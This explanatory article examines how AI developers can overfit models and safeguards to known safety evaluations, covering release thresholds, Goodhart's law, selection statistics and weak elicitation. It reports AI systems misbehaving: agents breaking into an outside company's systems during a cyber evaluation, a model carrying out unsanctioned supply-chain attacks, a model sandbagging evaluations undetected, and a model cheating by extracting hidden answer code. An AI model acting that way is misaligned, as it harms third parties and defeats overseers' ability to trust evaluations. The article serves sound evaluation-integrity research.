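# How AI developers can overfit models and safeguards to known safety evaluations

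## What threshold evaluations are and how they decide a release

A threshold evaluation is a test of an AI model whose result the developer compares with a level fixed in advance. If the result is on the wrong side of that level, the developer may have to add protections, delay a release or interrupt training. Large AI companies set out these levels and requirements in published safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A release is evaluation-gated if the framework allows it only when certain evaluations give specified results.

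Such a rule protects people only if the test results reflect the actual risk. A developer that knows the tests can adapt its model, safeguards or testing procedure to them, either deliberately or while fixing problems found in testing. The results then reflect the particular tasks, prompts and scoring rules more than the risk.

### From a feared harm to a safeguard

OpenAI has published most of the steps it follows for cyberattacks, so they make a good example. The company starts with a harm, in this case severe damage from hacking, whether a criminal directs the model or the model acts on its own. It then asks what a model would have to be able to do before that harm became a serious prospect. *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement OpenAI issued two days before it released GPT-6 Astra, gives two conditions for the framework's "Critical" level, either of which is enough. A model is Critical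 if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish when given only a high-level goal.

Testers can't test either condition directly without attacking critical systems, so they use proxy tasks. One that OpenAI used was ExploitBench, a benchmark in which the model writes attacks for public vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100% on it. In another task, experts had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and chained them. In the browser's case, opening a single web file let the model's code run commands on the host computer.

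Comparing the scores with the threshold takes judgment, because the scores are numbers and the Critical level is defined in two sentences. Even a perfect ExploitBench result satisfies neither sentence, because the flaws it tests were already known. OpenAI reached its rating by weighing all the evidence together. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports results on FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of attacks on real software and hardware. From GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, to Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "Elite". Someone who took "hardened" to mean Elite could have cited these results to argue for a lower rating.

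The last step is to assess the safeguards, which are measures added to reduce harm from a model, such as training it to refuse, removing knowledge from it, and filtering its inputs and outputs. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated Critical can still be released if the company shows that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, both from malicious users and from the model acting without authorisation. The company must meet this requirement during development as well as afterwards. For Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably, added monitoring that can halt a task midway, and at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. The capability result therefore determines how strong the safeguards must be, and further tests determine whether they are strong enough.

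OpenAI repeats the procedure for each kind of danger it tracks. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) (a system card is a developer's report on a model's training, tests and safeguards at release) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For biology, it lists the evaluations for the "High" level separately from those for "Critical". Two models can share a rating for one danger and differ on another. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol are both rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra is rated High for self-improvement.

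### What counts as passing

A model passes a dangerous-capability test by scoring low, which suggests that it lacks the ability and may be released with lighter safeguards. This gives developers an incentive to get low scores, whereas they usually compete for high scores on AI benchmarks. The result also depends on how hard testers try to draw out the ability, which is called elicitation. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards because a refusal would otherwise look the same as an inability.

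Safeguard tests measure how often the protected model still gives harmful help, and the model passes if it rarely does. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. OpenAI tested two models on its own set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so at most 8.5% of the attacks on Astra worked. An overall rate depends a good deal on the mix of tasks. Anthropic (2026) tested its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 7.1% of the time overall, but 0.2% in coding tasks and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. The same model would have had a lower overall rate on a benchmark with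 more coding tasks.

Behaviour tests measure how often a model deceives, cheats or sabotages when it has the chance, and a model passes if it does so rarely or never. OpenAI built one after AI agents taking a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. The new test used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and surrounded them with "honeypots", tempting targets that the model was not supposed to touch. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the honeypots in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

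Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a different behaviour test of the same model. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The zero therefore can't be read as a measure of how often Astra attacks things without permission in general. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the scenarios differ, and they don't prove that OpenAI had fitted Astra to its honeypots.

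### The Astra models on AISI's hardest cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a tester attacks. Until spring 2026, no model had finished AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company. Claude Mythos Preview was the first, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported in April. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI made it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. In the earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak path for models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy tests whether a model can discover and exploit a path that nobody planted.

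*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network used in the test, which belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research and has three separate domains for corporate business, management and research. The model starts on an attacker's machine with a network connection but no login for any domain. Its goal is to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's main administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. The model receives no guidance beyond this goal.

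*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in any earlier range.

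This result comes close to meeting the second condition of the Critical threshold, which is carrying through a new attack against a hardened target when given only a goal. But the target was easier to attack than AISI intended, because a mistake in the router's configuration let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Zorz lists other limitations of the test: no human defenders, one of Windows' stronger protections turned off for technical reasons, software patches from before September 2026, and none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on. AISI also noted that the scores may be too low, since a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved them. The results suggest that the models can do the kind of thing the threshold describes, but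 they don't show how well the models would do it against a defended company.

On August 7, with GPT-6 Astra still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model on September 3. GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating at its launch on November 17. AISI had tested a pre-release version of that model from November 10 to 13, and its report, published on December 1, said that the results supported OpenAI's rating. The published report therefore corroborated a decision that OpenAI had already made. Because AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards off, the report concerned only the first gate and contained no evidence about whether the safeguards work.

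### Anthropic's categories

Anthropic defines its levels by what a model could help someone do. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help a person with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2, the higher level, covers models that could help with the rarer skills needed to make new ones. A model reaches a separate autonomy threshold if it could replace large groups of leading scientists, or greatly speed up their work, in fields where rapid progress could be dangerous.

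Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as having reached CB-1 and deploys it with automated filters that try to detect and block requests for weapons help. Because Haiku 5.5 is well behind the company's best models, Anthropic ran only automated tests on it in this area and skipped the usual trials with human experts and participants. It concluded that Haiku 5.5 had not reached CB-2 because stronger Claude models had not. This inference is reasonable and saves a lot of work, but a mistake in testing the strongest model would carry over to the conclusions about smaller ones. The level alone does not determine the safeguards. Anthropic treats the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 as CB-1 too, but gives it broader protections that also restrict some biology research.

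### Who sees the tests, and when

The developer usually writes the framework, chooses or builds most of the tests, runs them and publishes the results. It can read the test items as well as the scores. Outside organisations add their own tests, usually by arrangement with the developer. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by AISI and by Apollo Research, a safety lab, alongside OpenAI's own.

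Developers get evaluation results at several points when they can still act on them. The August announcement about Astra was based on preliminary evaluations of an unfinished model, and OpenAI spent the following weeks strengthening its protections and holding back parts of the model's development. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from use inside the company. More results arrive in the final weeks before a launch. For its outside assessment of biological risk, SecureBio got access on October 26, reported first findings on October 30, received updated configurations from OpenAI on November 6, and delivered a final report on November 13, four days before release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

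In that window, OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra in response to a test by SecureBio. SecureBio had tested an early variant with the system-level filters off, leaving only the refusals trained into the model, and the variant rarely refused on a benchmark of requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. Testing ought to work this way, with an outsider finding a weakness and the developer fixing it before release. But a perfect score on the same benchmark doesn't show how broad the fix is. OpenAI may have restored the refusals across the whole subject, or mainly for requests resembling SecureBio's, and the second score would be the same in either case.

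Overfitting to a test means changing a model or safeguard in a way that improves its result on that test more than it improves what the test should measure. For example, retraining might cut the attack success rate from 40% to 5% on a safeguard test's 500 harmful requests, but from 40% to 30% on new requests of the same kind. Only 10 points of the 35-point improvement then carry over to new requests. Overfitting can happen without anyone intending it, though pressure to pass makes it more likely. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people gain by hitting it.

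Developers cause overfitting, knowingly or not. A model can also distort a test on its own if it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently. Either the developer or the model can cause sandbagging, which means the model scores below its true ability. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being caught.

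Scores are often misleading because of contamination, which means that test items or close copies of them were in the model's training data. OpenAI worried that contamination explained Astra's perfect ExploitBench result, so it built a replacement test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra still far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that it had discovered during the test. In a capability test, contamination tends to make a model look more dangerous than it is, but in a safeguard or behaviour test it can make the model look safer, which favours release.

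A test is held-out if the developer has not seen its items or used them in training or tuning. The V8 replacement has newer items but is not held-out, because OpenAI wrote it. Zero Energy came closer, since AISI and its partners built it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the models beat it the first time AISI tried them on it.

All of these are fixed suites. Every model gets the same tasks, so results can be compared, but the tasks can become known. In open-ended red teaming, people or automated attackers look for any failure and change tactics as the model responds, which makes the testing harder to prepare for and its results harder to compare. OpenAI used both on GPT-6 Astra. It re-ran jailbreaks from earlier rounds, then ran its newest automated attackers against the model.

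## Why a known test loses evidential value once passing it is required

A developer that can read a fixed test suite can keep changing its model until it passes, whether or not the changes make it safer. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) raises this problem for tests of the most serious dangers, such as those that could kill tens of thousands of people. The paper mainly argues for using evaluations to govern AI development, with developers delaying training or holding back a release when results are worrying. But it also lists hazards, including the risk that widely available safety tests would lead to models that behave well only superficially.

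A known test loses evidential value most clearly when researchers train a model directly to pass it. The results then no longer show how risky the model is, because the good behaviour probably won't carry over to situations outside the test. A company might do this deliberately to get through an outside audit, much as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. It might also do so by accident, through contamination, if someone puts the test questions online and they end up in the training data.

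Shevlane and colleagues saw that their own advice created a weaker pressure of the same kind. If developers never train on the tests but abandon every model that fails, the training methods that survive will be those whose models pass. Some of those methods will produce safe models, and others will produce models that hide their faults. The researchers feared that over time the field would select for deceptive alignment, in which a model has aims its developer didn't intend but behaves well during evaluation.

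They advised developers to fix the underlying problem instead of the score, and consider keeping some tests private. They offered no experiment and no estimate of the size of the effect, so they showed only that it is possible. How much a pass loses its value as evidence depends on how the developer responded to the test.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines this principle in terms of compliance, saying that companies required to meet a metric focus on the metric and neglect the outcome it is meant to measure.

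*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal but can't observe it, and so accepts anything that reaches a minimum score on a proxy. A release gate has the same structure. The goal is low risk, the proxy is the test result, and the regulator can be a government or a company's own safety team.

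*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Every imperfect score includes some error, so the best scores usually reflect luck as well as quality. If a developer tests twenty variants and picks the one with the lowest attack success rate, attacks will probably succeed more often in real use than they did in the test. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable. It is also the easiest form of Goodhart to correct for, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), because someone who knows how large the errors tend to be can adjust the score to compensate.

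*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes candidates into a range where the relationship between score and goal no longer holds. For example, among models that refuse between 50% and 90% of a test's harmful requests, more refusals might go with less harm in use. A developer that pushes the rate to 99.9% has left that range, and the remaining harm may come from attacks the test doesn't include, which a higher score wouldn't reduce.

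In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the score without changing what the score used to reflect. An automated grader might count any answer that opens with an apology as a refusal. Training the model to apologise would then improve the score, even if harmful instructions followed the apology. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has a similar example, about models trained to score highly with a second model that grades their answers. Good answers may tend to be long because they are informative, but learning to write longer answers doesn't by itself make a model's answers better.

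*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with different aims. This could be a product team that wants to launch. The team knows which test decides the launch and could run it on a more cautious configuration than customers will get. The other party can also be the model itself. The 2022 scaling-law experiments didn't cover this possibility because their models were too weak to manipulate their scores. GPT-6 Astra is capable of it, since it underperformed without being detected when OpenAI pushed it.

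These variants need different remedies. A longer test reduces noise, but it won't help if the grader mistakes apologies for refusals. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that the four categories are only candidate explanations for a failed evaluation. To assign a failure to one of them, a researcher needs evidence of the mechanism as well as the symptom.

### What a pass is worth

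A test can have a lot of evidential value to lose. Suppose 1,000 models come up for release, of which 800 are safe and 200 are dangerous. Safe models pass the test 95% of the time and dangerous ones 20% of the time, so 760 safe models and 40 dangerous ones pass. The share of dangerous models falls from 20% of all the models to 5% of those that pass.

Now suppose that developers tune their models to the test. The tuning makes no model safer, but it raises the pass rate of the dangerous ones to 80%. Then 160 dangerous models pass along with the 760 safe ones, so about 17% of the passing models are dangerous, which is hardly better than having no test. The overall pass rate also rises from 80% to 92%, which someone unaware of the tuning could easily mistake for progress.

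The likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of safe models divided by the pass rate of dangerous ones, fell from 4.75 (95/20) to about 1.19 (95/80). At a ratio of 1, a pass would be no evidence that a model is safe.

### Passing after several attempts

A developer can also weaken a test without training on it, by testing several variants of a model. If a safeguard test has 200 harmful prompts and allows five failures, a model with a true failure rate of 4% will fail on eight prompts on average, and its chance of passing is about 0.19. If the developer tests ten variants with the same true failure rate, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.814^10, or about 0.87.

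The developer can then release a variant with a measured failure rate of 2.5% or less. Its true rate is still 4%, and on 200 new prompts its chance of passing would again be 0.19. In practice, variants of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, so ten attempts would raise the chance of passing by less than this calculation suggests, and not at all if every variant failed on exactly the same prompts.

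Matt MacDermott argued in an Alignment Forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), that using a test to select models differs in kind from training on it and is less damaging. In his example, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the aims its developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. If the developer penalises failure during training, MacDermott expects misaligned models to learn to pass, so a passing model has about a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as with no test. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and tries another idea at random, a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned, by Bayes' rule.

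He compares this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker and test people by asking them to translate one sentence. The first stops strangers on the street and will probably find a real French speaker. The second puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, and will get people who looked up the translation.

The 50% figure depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently. A commenter objected that they are probably correlated, because many ideas will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard. The 200-prompt test shows how much correlation matters. Suppose a regulator thinks a developer's method is equally likely to produce models that all fail 1% of the time or models that all fail 4% of the time. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 98% chance of passing the test. If the developer tests one variant and it passes,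 the probability that the method is the better one rises from 50% to 84%. If the developer tests ten variants, with independent results, and reports only that at least one passed, the probability rises to just 53%. Readers of a system card therefore need to know how many variants the developer tried.

Developers also usually base their next attempt on what failed, which makes repeated testing more like training on the test. MacDermott acknowledges this, but notes that in ordinary machine learning, choosing between models by their scores on a separate data set causes far less overfitting than training on that data does.

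### When optimising a proxy is harmless

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines when pushing harder on a proxy stops helping. It writes the measured score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. In a safety test, G would be how safe a model is and M how safe it appears. The paper keeps only the candidates with the highest scores and checks whether M and G still rise together among them as the selection gets stricter.

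They found that the answer depends on how often very large errors occur. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, very large errors are extremely rare and selection is nearly harmless, although the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers shrinks very slowly towards zero. Suppose instead that the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, under which huge errors are uncommon but much less so than under a bell curve. Stricter selection then improves the goal at first and later makes it worse. Eventually the top scorers are no better than candidates picked at random, because their high scores come almost entirely from error.

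For errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective one should be. If the correlation between score and goal is ρ, the selected fraction shouldn't be smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). A correlation of 0.9 therefore justifies selecting only about the top half. A gate that a fifth of candidates pass would need a correlation of about 0.98, and selecting the top 1% would need 0.99995.

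Most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal. That assumption is doubtful in safety testing, because a dangerous model has more room to look better than it is. They constructed a case in which worse candidates have errors with thicker tails. In that case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent and worked through two cases. When both follow bell curves, selection keeps improving the goal as long as the goal varies more than the error. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the average goal among candidates scoring above a high cut-off m is roughly m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a goal variance of 4, an error variance of 1 and no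 covariance, the average goal rises by about four-fifths of any further increase in the cut-off. In the second case, the error has a thick tail and tends to be largest where the goal is low, so selection pushes the goal towards its minimum.

Fitting a model to known prompts could well produce errors with thick tails. Most changes to a model might move its score and its real safety by similar amounts, while training on the test items can take the score from failing to perfect without changing real safety. This is hard to confirm. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can write the true goal of a general-purpose AI system as a formula, so the tail of the error can't be known, nor can the point at which more optimisation does harm be found in advance. They conclude that harm is a plausible default and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.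 Their conclusion goes further than the theorems, which cover particular distributions and mostly describe extreme selection. Selection under a release gate is milder in one respect, because a developer allowed five failures can stop at five.

### Effort moves to what the test covers

A test can distort a developer's work even when its scores contain no noise. In a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, workers with several tasks shift their effort towards the tasks that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this model to an AI system in training, but the original is about people and fits a safety team just as well.

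Suppose quality has many dimensions and an evaluation covers only some of them. If whoever does the work has a fixed amount of effort, responds at least partly to the evaluation, and gets diminishing returns to effort on each dimension, then the uncovered dimensions get no more effort than they would under the ideal allocation, and usually less. Total quality is then lower than the same effort could have achieved.

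For example, suppose a team has 100 days to spend on two equally important protections, and the quality of each grows with the square root of the days spent on it. The best split is 50 days each. If the test covers only one protection, and the team therefore gives the untested one half as much weight, it will spend 80 days on the tested protection and 20 on the other. Total quality falls by only 5%, but the quality of the untested protection falls by 37%. The 37% drop may matter more, because an attacker can target the weaker protection.

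The theorem compares the outcome with an ideal use of the same 100 days, so it isn't an argument against testing. Without a test, the company might have given the team only 30 days. The distortion is also smaller when work on a tested dimension improves an untested one, as general refusal training might.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as models get more tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. If testing budgets grow only in proportion to the number of tools, testers will cover a shrinking share of the interactions. This assumes that a fixed share of the pairs need their own tests.

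### When tuning to a test makes a model safer

Not every response to a known test is overfitting. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) gives the example of a student who studies to raise a test score and ends up knowing more. Similarly, a developer whose model fails a biology test may train it to refuse dangerous biology requests of every kind.

Researchers who study how people respond to scoring rules use cause and effect to distinguish gaming from improvement. Gaming changes the features that a test measures without affecting the real outcome, an assumption that *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) states formally. Improvement changes something that causes the outcome, which also raises the score. For example, blocking the exact wording of the test prompts is gaming, while making the model better at recognising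 what a request is for is improvement, because it also affects requests that aren't in the test.

It's hard to design a test that rewards only improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) proves that rewarding improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem. For a regulator, that would mean knowing which features of a model make it safe.

Most tuning probably both makes models safer and helps dangerous models pass. A reply to MacDermott's post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, gives a condition for when the net effect is good. The odds that a passing model is safe equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Making models safer raises the odds before the test, while helping dangerous models pass lowers the ratio. Tuning therefore makes a passing model more likely to be safe only if it raises the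 odds before the test by a larger factor than it lowers the ratio.

The example of 1,000 models shows how demanding this can be. Safe models pass 95% of the time in every row of the table.

| Effect of tuning | Dangerous before the test | Pass rate of dangerous models | Dangerous among passing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Dangerous models pass more often, none becomes safer | 20% | 80% | 17% |
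| The same, but half the dangerous models become safe | 10% | 80% | 8.6% |
| The same, but about 70% of the dangerous models become safe | 5.9% | 80% | 5% |

Making half of the dangerous models safe is a large improvement, but 80 dangerous models out of 1,000 now pass the test, compared with 40 before anyone tuned to it. For a pass to be as strong evidence of safety as it was before, the tuning has to make about 70% of the dangerous models safe. So a developer can truthfully report that its models have become safer even though a pass has become weaker evidence that any one of them is safe. Scores on the known test can't show how much weaker that evidence has become, though items the developer hasn't seen can give some indication.

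### Whether the test measured the danger to begin with

The argument so far assumes that the test was good before anyone tuned to it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubt that developers can show this. They focus on proxy tasks, where a low score is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the proxy task to do the dangerous one. If there is another way to cause the harm, a model can fail the proxy and still be dangerous.

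In a small example of this problem, a router mistake in AISI's Zero Energy range let the Astra models bypass the outer networks. A proxy task that tested only whether a model could break into those networks would have measured a skill that the attack did not require.

Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption is hardest to justify for models that act on their own, because such models may find routes no human would think of. They see similar difficulties in two other things evaluators must do, identifying every relevant threat and drawing out the model's full ability. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and outside experts to review the justifications. They think development should stop if the justifications are inadequate.

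The best reply draws on Barnett and Thiergart's own concessions. They accept that a proxy may be justifiable when the concern is misuse by people, because evaluators then only need to understand the possible routes as well as the attackers do. They also accept that evaluations provide useful information even when nobody can justify the assumptions. A test can be valuable without stopping every dangerous model. In the original example, a fifth of the dangerous models passed, but the test still cut the share of dangerous models from 20% to 5%. Shevlane and colleagues likewise call evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and want developers to combine it with other ways of assessing risk.

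This reply works fairly well for misuse. It's less convincing for models that act on their own, because the calculation requires an estimate of how often dangerous models pass, and there is no good sample of such models to base it on.

Tuning makes the problem with proxies worse. In an ordinary model, the skill that a proxy tests may develop alongside the skills needed to cause harm, which would make a low score a fair sign that the model is weak in those skills too. If a developer trains away only the tested skill, a low score is no longer evidence that the others are weak.

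## How a dangerous-capability score can fall while the capability remains

A developer can get a low score on a dangerous-capability test by training away the tested skill, or by keeping the same model and changing how the test is run. A hurried team might make most of these test changes innocently, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether a change was deliberate.

### Weak elicitation

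The simplest way to get a low score is to make little effort to draw out the model's abilities. If a developer tests its model with one plain prompt, a small computing budget and no extra training, the model will fail some tasks that it could complete with more help. A determined user can still find those abilities. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's capability result as a lower bound, and recommends that developers publish it with the elicitation conditions so that others know what the testers tried.

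Anthropic used weak elicitation when it tested Claude 3 in 2024. It tried to draw out the model's weapons and hacking abilities by training it on examples written by an earlier Claude. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that training a model on a weaker model's answers often recovers only part of a hidden ability, however many answers it gets. They said this weakened the conclusions anyone could draw from tests like Anthropic's. Their experiment doesn't show how much higher Claude 3 would have scored with better examples, and nothing suggests Anthropic wanted a low score.

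How much elicitation is enough depends on who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether the elicitation they promise would match that of likely attackers. One company scored 75%. It had promised further training, teams of cooperating models and whatever tools worked best, but hadn't explained what resources it assumed attackers would have.

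### Refusals counted as inability

If a developer leaves the safeguards on during a capability test, refusals count as failures, so better refusal training lowers the score. The knowledge stays in the model, and someone can still extract it with a jailbreak or further training.

OpenAI saw this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 0.0 on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer them. OpenAI then trained the model to stop refusing and to get better at biology and web browsing, and the new version beat the human expert baseline on the same questions. Some of that gain was new skill, so the gap between the two scores overstates how much ability the refusals had hidden.

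Other companies have published dangerous-capability results that don't separate refusal from inability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) reviewed what developers had published by early 2025. Google had reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with the safeguards on, and said refusals had increased but gave no rate. Meta described some of its cyber tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. The reports don't show how far refusals lowered the scores.

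The remedy is to test the model before and after adding safeguards and report both results. The first shows what the model can do, and the second shows how often it will do it for a malicious user. If a model is weak and refuses reliably, it is probably safe even as an open-weight release. If it is weak but compliant, it may be safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model. A dangerous model that refuses may be suitable for controlled online access if the developer protects the weights from theft, but one that complies shouldn't be released in any form.

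Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models. They had no versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the models to answer. They then turned the questions into open-ended requests, kept the 39 that an automated filter classified as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
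|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 would have scored level with Gemini 1.5 Pro on a refusal test alone and level with GPT-4o on a knowledge test alone. With only 39 requests, a rate of 10–15% means four to six answers, so the figures are best read as an illustration of the method.

Reporting results with and without safeguards prevents this confusion only if the version without safeguards has none. Anthropic, for example, tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often that version still refused.

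### Weaker versions and missing tools

Developers often test a model while they are still training it, so the version they test may be weaker than the one they release. They may also withhold tools that users will have, such as a web browser. The score then understates what the released system can do.

Evaluators can have good reasons to withhold a tool. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) discusses a test of whether a model can discover software flaws. With internet access, the model may look the flaw up. Without internet access, the test no longer resembles a real attack, because attackers have the internet. A developer could run the test both ways, at roughly twice the cost.

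A developer may test a version of a model other than the one it releases. OpenAI did this when it ran its worst-case tests of gpt-oss on a near-final checkpoint, a version saved late in training. OpenAI said the checkpoint's abilities were similar to the final model's, and nothing in this example suggests that testing the checkpoint lowered the score.

### Excluded and repeated runs

Testers also have to decide which runs to count. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had trouble deciding this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

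METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours because few long tasks were left. Counting the cheating runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. The figures differ because a run that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was below the Critical level for AI self-improvement.

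If a threshold were 24 hours, the model would be below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. A developer could also repeat only the runs that went surprisingly well, claiming that something must have been wrong with the task. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation shows how much such choices can matter, but METR published all three figures, so it isn't a case of a developer choosing the convenient one.

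### Changing the test or the threshold

Suppose a model crosses the threshold on a dangerous-capability test, and its developer decides the test was too easy to be meaningful. The developer can write a harder test, which the model fails, or raise the threshold. Either change lowers the model's rating without changing its abilities.

In the chemistry results, whether a model counts as too dangerous can depend on the threshold. If Bowen and colleagues set the limit at 60% accuracy, o1 and GPT-4o are over it, but at 80% all four models are under it. Gekker and colleagues want everyone to agree on thresholds while designing the tests, because disputes do much more damage once the results are in.

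Sometimes a developer should replace a test. OpenAI did so in the middle of its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, when it suspected contamination in ExploitBench, and the model still received a Critical rating.

### METR's 2024 protocol

In 2024, METR published an example protocol for testing whether models could do serious harm by acting on their own, along with guidelines on elicitation. Together they were the first detailed defence against most of these problems. METR hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way, and described the elicitation guidelines as informed guesses.

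The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes to 256 hours. Tasks at each level take about four times as long as those at the level below. Testers average the model's success rate at each level and add the seven averages to get L. The model's score in hours is H = 4^L / 60. METR thought a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe.

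In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time at the five lowest levels and never at the top two, which gives an L of 3.34 and an H of 1.7 hours. If poor elicitation lowered its success rate by 20 percentage points on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, and by the same amount on tasks of one to four hours, L would fall to 2.94 and H to 0.98 hours, just under the one-hour threshold.

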